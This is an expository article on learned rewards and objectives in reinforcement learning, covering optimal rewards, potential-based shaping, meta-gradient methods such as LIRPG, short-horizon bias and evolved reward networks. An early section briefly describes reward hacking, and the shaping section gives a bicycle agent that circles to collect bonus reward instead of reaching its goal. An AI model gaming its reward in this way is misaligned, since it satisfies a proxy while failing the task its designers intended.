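# Learned rewards and objectives in reinforcement learning: speeding up training, teaching student agents, and transfer to new dynamics

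## What a learned reward or objective is, and its three uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. People usually write the function that computes the reward and choose the learning rule that uses rewards to change the agent's behaviour.

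A computer can instead fit either of these from data. A learned reward is a reward function fitted this way. "Learned objective" is a broader term for any fitted loss function or update rule that an agent trains on. Researchers have used learned objectives to make an agent learn faster, to let a teacher shape how a student agent learns, and to carry a goal into an environment with different dynamics.

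### States, policies and returns

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, such as a position on a grid. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, each of which ends in a terminal state such as a goal. An agent's lifetime is its whole training run, which usually spans many episodes.

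The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps further off is worth about a third as much. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Two further quantities come up constantly: the value $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ there. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of every Q-value, corrects it after each step, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

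Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. If the policy has parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say), the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable, and $G_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, so actions that led to high returns become more frequent. The formula is the same wherever the rewards in $G_t$ come from, so changing the reward function produces a different learner without changing the algorithm.

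### The designer's reward and the reward used in training

A reward function normally both evaluates the agent's behaviour and guides its learning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, treat these as separate choices. The designer's reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, defines the task and measures how good the result is. The agent may train on a different reward, which the same papers call an intrinsic or internal reward.

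Sometimes the training reward differs from the intended objective by accident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates them. This can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the training reward but does badly at the intended task.

But a designer may also want the two to differ. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the choice of a training reward as an optimisation problem. Take an agent $A$, a set $R_A$ of candidate reward functions, and a distribution of environments $E$. Let $h$ be the history that results when $A$ learns in $E$ on reward $r$, and let $F(h)$ be the designer's score for that history. The optimal reward is

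$$r_A^{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

A reward is optimal for a particular agent, and an agent with another learning algorithm or a longer lifetime may need a different reward.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues ran a Q-learning agent for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst in this way. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the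 agent from eating often enough. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for food would learn that drinking leads to eating. The thirst penalty applies in every version of this environment, so with it a new agent has to learn only where the food and water are.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the limit itself, which was the number of steps the agent planned ahead. The agent searched for worms in a 3-by-3 grid of dead-end corridors. From some squares the next worm was eight steps away, so an agent that planned fewer steps found no reward in any direction and chose at random. The alternative reward added a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken in its current state. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the agent could not plan, or at depth 8 and above, where the designer's reward was already enough. At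 the depths in between it improved performance greatly, and in some cases an agent with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps deeper with the designer's reward.

Under a second limit, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only from the worm's own square. Training on the designer's reward then yielded 0.0000086 worms per step, far worse than moving at random (0.0060). The best alternative reward yielded 0.0745, and an agent that kept track of the worm's possible locations yielded 0.1153.

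These comparisons somewhat favour the alternative reward, because Sorg and colleagues chose the recency bonus with the agent's limit in mind and tuned the reward while leaving most of the agent's other settings at conventional values. They did vary one setting, the resolution of the agent's value estimates, on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a line. A better reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. Every practical agent has limits, so the conjecture rules out very little in practice, but it suggests that the gain should shrink as agents get stronger.

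### Adding reward without changing the task

Extra reward can also lead an agent not to finish its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a bicycle on a row of squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If 3 is added for each move towards the goal to speed up learning, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so it gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

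The cure is to take the bonus away again when the agent goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each reward the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the shaped rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

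$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=G+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added on arrival in a state and subtracted on departure, at the same discount, which leaves only the first and last terms. If the potential is zero in terminal states, the shaped return is $G-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so every policy's return from a given start falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In a task that never ends, the last term, $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero if $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded.

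The condition on terminal states is easy to break. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. A nonzero potential at that point rewards the agent for stopping in one state rather than another, which can change the optimal policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling or potential-based shaping may make a worse policy optimal. A learned reward therefore isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless whoever fits it builds in the potential-based form. Most handmade rewards also lack this guarantee. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use pure potential-based shaping and mostly rely on heuristic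 rewards that may be biased.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can help the agent find it faster. If the potential equals the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that looks only one step ahead can then choose as well as one that plans to the end of the episode. Gupta and colleagues describe the same benefit as a smaller search space. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, good shaping rules out the half that does not contain the goal.

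*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, the two agents make identical corrections to their estimates, because the potentials contribute $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each correction, through the reward in the first agent and through the estimates in the second. They also choose actions with identical probabilities under the usual selection rules, which depend only on differences between Q-values in a state. Potential-based shaping in this setting is therefore a choice of starting estimates, and a bad choice can slow the agent down.

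Müller and Kudenko showed that the effect of shaping depends heavily on the agent's initial Q-values. They used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, which should give the best possible guidance. The agent converged quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the initial values are too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, even the best one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they are too low, a poor action looks good if the agent happens to try it first, so the agent keeps repeating it.

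Even without shaping, rewards that make the same policy optimal can differ in how fast agents learn from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world and found roughly 5,000 that made a chosen target policy optimal. Q-learning agents trained on those 5,000 for 10,000 steps differed widely in how often they preferred the right action. On a chain of 60 states, an agent learned faster with a penalty for every step than with a single reward at the goal, though both make the same behaviour optimal. Many rewards can therefore specify the same task, and a method that learns rewards can look for one that speeds up training.

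### How much of the learning rule to learn

A reward is the narrowest thing one might learn. Let $\eta$ be the learned parameters, $\theta_k$ the agent's parameters after $k$ updates, $D_k$ its recent experience, and $\alpha$ the step size. With a learned reward $r_\eta$, the agent keeps its usual algorithm, such as the policy gradient above, and computes the return $G_t$ from $r_\eta$.

One can go further and learn the loss function, the quantity that training reduces:

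$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta_k,D_k).$$

A method can learn just part of the loss. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* starts from a family of algorithms that includes PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and learns only the "drift" function, the part of the objective that penalises large changes to the policy.

Widest of all is a learned update rule,

$$\theta_{k+1}=U_\eta(\theta_k,D_k),$$

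in which even the intermediate quantities are open. Standard algorithms predict values because people decided that values were worth predicting. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* the fitted rule determines both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, took up the same idea and found that the resulting predictions picked out upcoming events such as large rewards.

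The wider forms can express more but require more of the agent. Any algorithm that takes rewards can train on a learned reward, but a learned update rule needs an agent that produces the outputs the rule works on.

### Inner loop and outer loop

Most methods for learning an objective from students' results use two nested loops. Each pass starts with a task and a student, an agent whose initial parameters are usually random. In the inner loop, the student trains on the current learned objective. The procedure then scores the student by the designer's reward. The outer loop changes the objective's parameters $\eta$ so that later students should score higher, then repeats the process with another task and student. The optimal reward problem fits this procedure, and Singh and colleagues' search through a list of 3,240 candidates is a very simple outer loop.

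The outer loop can have information that the student will lack. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), detailed rewards from the designer are available while the intrinsic reward is being learned, but only sparse rewards are available when it is tested.

Trying every candidate becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. One alternative is an evolution strategy, which samples many values of $\eta$, runs the inner loop with each, and shifts the sampling towards the values that did well. Another is to follow the meta-gradient, the derivative of the student's later performance with respect to $\eta$, taken through the student's updates. A whole lifetime takes a lot of compute to simulate and is even harder to differentiate, so most methods for long training runs look only one or a few student updates ahead, according to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023).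 It is not well established which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that hardly anyone had compared them.

### Three uses

What separates the uses is how much changes between learning the objective and using it.

When a learned reward is used to speed up training, only the student's random initial parameters change. The student uses the same algorithm and faces tasks from the same distribution as before. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) learned a reward for a set of rooms with a hidden goal. New agents trained on it found and exploited the goal more efficiently than agents trained on the designer's reward. Learning the reward took many agent lifetimes in the outer loop, so the method saves experience overall only if enough later students use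 the reward.

In teaching, the student changes. It may run a different algorithm from the students on which the objective was fitted, or its policy may have changed since the teacher (a person, an algorithm or another model) last observed it. Zheng and colleagues tested the first kind of change by learning a reward with actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with value estimates. The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) addresses the second kind by recomputing the reward in each round from the student's current policy. In one worked case, the teacher first penalises the worst action, then also penalises the second worst once the student stops choosing the worst.

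Transfer means reusing a reward after the environment changes, in particular its dynamics. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward in a grid world with a dark room, where the agent could not tell two squares apart, and reused it in a world where a fan blew the agent backwards. The reused reward yielded 0.0782 worms per step in the windy world, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned there and 0.0335 for the designer's reward. Both tuned rewards penalised the agent for entering squares that its own model predicted badly, which helped in both worlds. Other rewards transfer less well, since a fitted reward can include shaping that is harmless only under the dynamics in which it was learned.

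Zheng and colleagues compared transferring a learned reward with transferring a trained policy, using a method called RL² for the policy. With the environment unchanged, the policy did better because it was ready to act at once, while a student given only the reward had to start from random behaviour. They then swapped left with right and up with down. The transferred policy did poorly, but the learned reward still trained new agents well because it depended on the states the agent reached, not the actions that led to them.

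## Learning a reward through the student's own updates

The meta-gradient gives a direction in which to change a reward to improve it, whereas an outer loop that scores candidate rewards one at a time only shows which candidate is best. The meta-gradient exists because a student's new parameters are a differentiable function of the rewards the student has just received. Differentiating the student's update shows how the new parameters would differ if the reward for some action had been slightly higher.

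### From the designer's score back to the reward

The learned reward is usually a neural network with parameters $\eta$. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample a task and a fresh student with random parameters.
2. Let the student act, compute the learned reward for each step, and update the policy by the policy gradient on those rewards. Do this $N$ times.
3. Let the updated student act again, and add up the designer's rewards.
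4. Differentiate that total with respect to $\eta$, back through the $N$ updates, and move $\eta$ a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Continue with the same student until its lifetime ends, then start again with a new task and a new student.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the gradient for a single update. The student takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and moves its parameters from $\theta$ to

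$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,G_\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),\qquad G_\eta=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,r_\eta(s_i,a_i).$$

Let $J$ be the expected return under the designer's reward. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta')=\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\theta',\qquad \nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

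The factor $\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')$ is the ordinary policy gradient on the designer's reward, taken at the updated parameters. The factor $\nabla_\eta\theta'$ measures how the learned rewards changed those parameters. Their product raises the learned reward for an action if making that action more likely improves the designer's return, and lowers it if doing so reduces that return. The designer's reward enters only as sampled numbers, so it doesn't need a formula and can be, for example, a game score.

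The chain rule also applies when $\eta$ parameterizes something other than a reward, so the same gradient can train a whole update rule. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) takes the rewards as given and differentiates through $N$ updates to improve the student's starting policy.

### One step by hand

In a simple example, each episode is a single choice between two actions, and the designer's reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The student has one parameter $\theta$ and picks the first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a softmax over the two actions. It starts at $\theta=0$, so $p=0.5$. The learned rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ both start at 0, and the inner step size is 1. The example uses expected gradients to avoid sampling noise.

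The student's expected learned reward is $p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2$. Its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$, so the update gives

$$\theta'=0.25\,(r_1-r_2).$$

Both rewards are 0, so the update does not change the student's parameter. But raising $r_1$ slightly would have raised $\theta'$ by 0.25 times the increase, and raising $r_2$ by the same amount would have lowered $\theta'$ equally. The designer's return after the update is the new probability $p'$, whose slope with respect to $\theta'$ is $p'(1-p')=0.25$. Multiplying this slope by each reward's effect on $\theta'$ gives a meta-gradient of $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$ for $r_1$ and $-0.0625$ for $r_2$.

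An outer step of size 10 sets the learned rewards to +0.625 and −0.625. The next student update gives $\theta'=0.25\times1.25=0.3125$, which raises the probability of the better action to about 0.58.

The designer's reward would have lifted it to 0.56. The learned reward does better only because its two values are 1.25 apart instead of 1, and further outer steps would widen the gap without limit. A larger reward acts like a larger step size, and in this task a larger step always helps. In practice, a bound on the reward stops this growth. The 2018 method keeps each reward between −1 and 1, and at that limit one update would take this student to 0.62.

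The result also depends on how the student is built. If it had a separate parameter for each action, the meta-gradient would be ±0.125 and the same outer step would take the student to 0.78.

The outer loop gets very little signal for improving the reward when the student rarely picks the better action, which is when the student most needs a better reward. If the student in the example picks that action only 1% of the time, both slopes shrink to about 0.01, and the meta-gradient falls to about 0.0001, over 600 times smaller than before.

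### Learning the reward while one student trains

The 2018 method, LIRPG, simplifies the procedure to a single student on a single task. The student trains on the designer's reward plus a small multiple of the learned reward, and LIRPG updates $\eta$ once after each student update. Evaluating the updated student would normally require a new batch of experience, but LIRPG reuses the old batch and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take it.

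Zheng, Oh and Singh compared an actor-critic agent with and without LIRPG's learned reward on 15 Atari games, over 50 million steps and five runs per game. The learned reward improved the score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. They also tested a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive, and the learned reward beat it on all the games except Space Invaders and Asterix. These margins probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat, because they plotted the best results from a search over six weights for the learned reward and four values of another setting. They kept the plain agent at its default settings and tuned the bonus on only two games.

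A second set of experiments avoids most of this problem because it involved no tuning for individual tasks. The students were simulated robots learning to move, and they received the designer's accumulated reward only once every 20 steps, which makes it harder to tell which actions earned it. LIRPG improved on PPO in four of five tasks and did worse in the fifth, a four-legged "Ant". A further experiment removed the designer's reward from the student's training and kept it only in the outer loop. Performance stayed about the same in three tasks, fell in one and rose in another. The learned reward alone therefore carried enough information about the task to train the student.

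LIRPG learns its reward from the same steps on which the student trains, so the comparison already includes the experience used to learn the reward. But the student must use a policy gradient, since the derivation differentiates $\log\pi_\theta$. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* removes this requirement by replacing the student in the calculation with a simplified learner that plans a few steps ahead. The resulting approximate update works with any kind of student.

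### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

LIRPG's reward trains only the student it is learned alongside, so the 2018 results don't show whether such a reward could train a new student. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the full procedure, in which every lifetime starts with a random policy. The student trains on the learned reward alone. The reward network is recurrent, so it has a memory, and its input is the whole history of the lifetime: states, actions, designer's rewards and the ends of episodes. The policy has no memory and its input is only the current state, so information from one episode can affect behavior in the next only through the reward and the updates it causes.

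They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. At their settings for the first test world, this comes to about 500 million steps. One student's lifetime in that world lasts at most 20,000 steps, so learning the reward could save steps overall only if thousands of later students used it.

That world, Empty Rooms, has four rooms and an invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward led students to squares they had not visited until they found the goal, and from then on it led them straight back to it. Two handmade exploration bonuses, one for rarely visited states and the other for transitions that the agent predicted badly, kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal.

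Random ABC is a 5-by-5 room with three objects. At the start of each lifetime, object A gets a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An episode ends when the student reaches an object, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. Students trained on the learned reward came close to a sensible handwritten strategy, which tries A once, tries C once, and then keeps going to the better one. In one lifetime, with A worth 0.2 and C worth 0.1, the reward steered the student to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and back to A in the third. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

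Key-Box adds a key that the student must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. Picking up the key earns no reward, and every object moves to a random place before each episode, which gives more than 3 billion states. Students trained on the designer's reward never learned to open a box. Students trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally, because the key is needed in every lifetime and the outer loop had many lifetimes in which to learn this.

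In the last world, Non-stationary ABC, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the student's choices more random just when its old habit was about to lower its score. Students trained on the learned reward recovered from the swap faster than those trained on the other rewards.

In these four worlds, the learned reward used experience from all the earlier lifetimes, while the other rewards started each lifetime without any. The comparisons therefore show that a reward can store experience with a family of tasks, but not that a reward is the best place to store it.

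### What the reward reads and what it is judged on

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Taking away the history, so that the reward depended only on the current step, hurt performance badly. This is unsurprising, because such a reward cannot distinguish a square the student has searched from one it has not.

They also changed the outer objective from the lifetime return, the total of the designer's rewards over the whole lifetime, to the return of a single episode. Performance fell in every world except Empty Rooms, because a single episode's return leaves out any benefit that exploration brings in later episodes. In Random ABC, for example, object A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so trying A instead of C lowers that episode's return by 0.25 on average. But an agent that knows which of the two is better can earn an average of about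 0.40 in each remaining episode, 0.15 more than by always choosing C. In Empty Rooms, searching can raise the return of the same episode, so the shorter objective does little harm.

Each outer step covers only five student updates, far less than a lifetime, so a second network estimates the designer's reward over the rest of the lifetime. The meta-gradient uses this estimate in place of the missing experience. The horizon is still limited because the outer discount factor is 0.99 per step, which gives a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of its full weight.

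Keeping this estimate separate from the student's own value estimates matters because the student's estimates, though convenient to reuse, are for a different objective. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) studied agents that learn their own discount factor, which is usually lower than the outer objective's. Reusing the agent's value estimates biased the meta-gradient towards short-sighted policies and made training fail completely on a toy problem. A second value estimate, trained with the outer discount factor, fixed the problem.

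### How many updates to differentiate through

A change to the reward affects every later update, and a student's lifetime can contain thousands of them. Ordinary backpropagation has to store the parameters and intermediate results of each one, so memory use grows with the number of updates. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes ways to use less memory, such as recomputing some results instead of storing them. The usual practice is instead to truncate the calculation, looking only a few updates ahead.

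Truncation favours whatever helps within the window. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this short-horizon bias and measured it for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They used a toy problem with noisy gradients and a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others. A schedule of learning rates and momentum optimised for the loss after 250 steps ended at a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which at each step minimised the loss one step ahead, ended at 63.86, worse than the best fixed settings (42.19). Cutting the learning rate lowers the loss at once by damping the noise in the steep directions, but it nearly stops progress in the shallow ones. The greedy choice was optimal if the gradients had no noise or if all directions were equally steep.

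A longer window did not solve the problem. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues tuned one learning-rate schedule to minimise the loss after 100 steps and another to minimise it after 20,000. By step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher under the 100-step schedule than under the other.

Whether this carries over to learned rewards is less certain. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have seen the bias mainly in learning rates and similar settings, and that several studies of other learned structures found no significant bias. But a learned reward partly acts as a learning rate, since its size served as the step size in the two-action example. Exploration is another reason to expect the bias, because a trial whose benefit comes only after the window closes appears only as a loss. The episode-return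 results in Random ABC are an example, although there it was the objective that was too short.

Longer windows, however, add noise. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) varied the window for an agent that played the game Snake while learning four settings of its own algorithm, including the discount factor.

| Updates differentiated through | Final return | Spread of the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
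|---|---|---|
| None (settings fixed) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |

On a simpler prediction problem, they averaged 256 estimates of each meta-gradient to reduce noise, and longer windows then did better. So the decline beyond three updates in Snake probably comes from noise in the meta-gradient estimates. The mixture, which gives more weight to the shorter windows, matched the best single window with much less spread. Each figure averages only three runs, and the one-update agent's results varied a great deal between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

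The second update introduces another error. The learned reward changes the policy, and the new policy collects different experience for the next update, but plain backpropagation treats that experience as fixed. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, examined the term that corrects for this, which most meta-gradient methods leave out. In their experiment, the outer loop learned two learning rates for agents on a simple choice problem. Without the correction, it drifted away from the best settings even when it started near them. With the correction and no truncation, it converged on them, but the variance of its gradient estimate was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the plain one-update estimate. Their results also suggest that a longer window does not always reduce the bias.

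The correction gives an action credit for rewards that arrive after later updates. The lifetime return also does this in the 2020 method, because it weights each action by all the designer's reward still to come, including reward from later episodes. This may partly explain why that method could learn to explore across episodes with a window of only five updates.

Vuorio and colleagues also tried an evolution strategy, which needs no backpropagation. In a grid world, it quickly found a good solution but then drifted away from it. They concluded that every estimator they tested had severe drawbacks and that none was good enough to train complex learned components on hard problems. Their tests were small, so this conclusion is tentative.

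The outer loop can also take later updates into account without differentiating through them. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021), the student continues for several more updates after the window, and the policy it reaches becomes a fixed target. The outer loop then adjusts the learned parameters so that the student gets closer to that target within the window. On 57 Atari games, an agent that tuned its own settings with ordinary meta-gradients reached a median of about 350% of the human score. Matching a target one update ahead raised this to about 500%, and matching one four updates ahead, along with its value estimates, raised it to about 610%. In the paper's breakdown, the longer horizon accounted for about 30% of the total gain, and a better-behaved outer objective accounted for the rest. These agents learned settings such as discount factors,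 not rewards, so learned rewards may not bring a gain of the same size.

At large scale, it may only be practical to differentiate through a single policy update, but that can be enough. *DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts the video a robot would see, so that a policy can practise on imagined footage. It differentiates through one policy update and adjusts the world model, which has over a billion parameters, to raise the updated policy's return in a simulator. Across five simulators, policies trained in this world model succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often than policies trained in one fitted to predict pixels, even though its pixel errors were 17% larger.

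### Knowledge of what to do and of how to do it

An outer loop can also store what it learns in something other than a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two such methods: RL², whose recurrent policy adapts through its memory over the whole lifetime, and MAML, which learns starting parameters that need only a few ordinary updates to adapt to a new task. When nothing changed between learning and use, students with the learned reward started behind RL² but ended close to it, and they overtook MAML during training.

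In Random ABC, swapping left with right and up with down made both the RL² policy and MAML fail, but the learned reward still worked. It also worked for students with four extra diagonal moves and for the Q-learning students. RL² and MAML could not be tested with the new moves, because their policies have no outputs for them, or with Q-learning, because their policies are tied to their own way of learning.

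Their explanation is that a policy captures how to do something, while a reward captures what to do and leaves each student to work out how. The 2020 reward evidently came to depend on the states reached, although its input included past actions and its design didn't require this dependence. LIRPG's reward is a function of the state and the action, so it would reward the wrong moves if the controls were reversed.

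However, the division isn't clean. In Non-stationary ABC, the reward turned negative before the swap because these students needed time to abandon a habit. The reward's timing therefore reflects how a particular kind of student learns, and a student that adapted at once would do better without the early change. The Q-learning result shows that a reward can still work after one change of algorithm in one small room, but not that the same reward is best for two different students.

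The changes in these tests were also mild. The rooms were small grids, the reversed controls left the map and objects as they were, and the family of goals stayed the same. There is no reason to expect a reward for finding and returning to the best object to help with a different kind of task. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* reports this limit for a recurrent reward trained by ordinary reinforcement learning instead of meta-gradients. The reward sped up learning on new variations of familiar tasks but did poorly on kinds of task that were absent from its training.

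## Other ways to build a reward that speeds up training

A meta-gradient requires the student's updates to be differentiable, and in practice it covers only a few updates. An outer loop can avoid both limits by training each student to the end and using only its score. Each score then requires a full training run, so the choice of which reward to try next matters a lot. The method can randomly perturb a reward network or ask a language model to edit the reward's code. If there are many related tasks, a method can instead learn in advance which states are valuable, so that a new task needs no search.

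### Evolving a reward network

Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small networks that output rewards. Each outer step makes 16 copies of the network's parameters $\eta$, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each copy, and trains a new agent on each. With $F_i$ the score of agent $i$, $n$ the number of copies, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\beta$ a step size, the update is

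$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\frac{\beta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

The parameters therefore move towards the copies that produced good agents. A good agent here is one that learns quickly, because the outer loop minimises

$$n_{\text{steps}}+100\,\max(0,\;C_{\text{solved}}-C_{\text{final}}),$$

the number of training steps plus 100 for each point by which the agent's final return falls short of the level that counts as solving the task. Asking for speed directly made a difference. When the outer loop considered only the final return, the evolved rewards sped up training on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) but not on Cliff Walking (crossing a grid beside a cliff).

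The network produced either a potential-based term or an unrestricted bonus for the state reached, and this output was either added to the designer's reward or used in its place. In all four environments, at least one of these forms trained agents faster than the designer's reward alone. Adding the potential-based term was dependable but often no faster than using the designer's reward alone. Adding the unrestricted bonus never failed completely and was often faster, though it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The potential-based term was more likely to fail on its own, perhaps because its sum telescopes, so the return from a given start depends only on where and when the episode ends.

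The outer objective also affected the rewards. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the unrestricted rewards trained agents fastest, but the agents levelled off at a return of about 3,000, the level that counted as solved. The objective gave no credit for higher returns.

Since the outer loop uses only scores, any learning algorithm can serve as the student. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a finished reward also works for algorithms it was not evolved with. Rewards evolved with Q-learning or a deep version of it greatly sped up training for closely related algorithms. In a harder test, rewards evolved with TD3, an actor-critic method, were used to train PPO, which learned moderately faster in one environment and reached a higher final return in the other. With some rewards, the new algorithm first learned a good policy and then got worse, so Ferreira and colleagues suggest stopping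 training early. Changing the students' learning rates and network sizes did little harm.

Learning one reward took 50 outer steps with 16 agents each, so at least 800 training runs. On 16 processor cores, this took about 8 minutes for Cliff Walking and 28 hours for HalfCheetah, excluding an earlier search for good settings. The paper's figure of 30–65% fewer training steps applies to its synthetic environments, in which a network replaces both the dynamics and the reward. For reward networks, the paper gives learning curves but no summary figure for the reduction in training steps.

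### Learning a potential from related tasks

The ideal potential for reward shaping is the task's optimal value function, but finding it amounts to solving the task. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network on many related tasks to estimate the optimal values of a task it has not seen.

The network splits each Q-value into the value of the state and the advantage of the action. On each sampled task, the method collects some experience and takes one Q-learning step from the shared parameters $\theta$ to task-specific parameters $\phi_i$. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to reduce

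$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\big\|Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_{\phi_i}(s,a)\big\|^2,$$

so that the shared network starts closer to where each task would take it. This does involve differentiating through one update, but the update belongs to the value network. A student that later uses the state values as its potential can run any algorithm.

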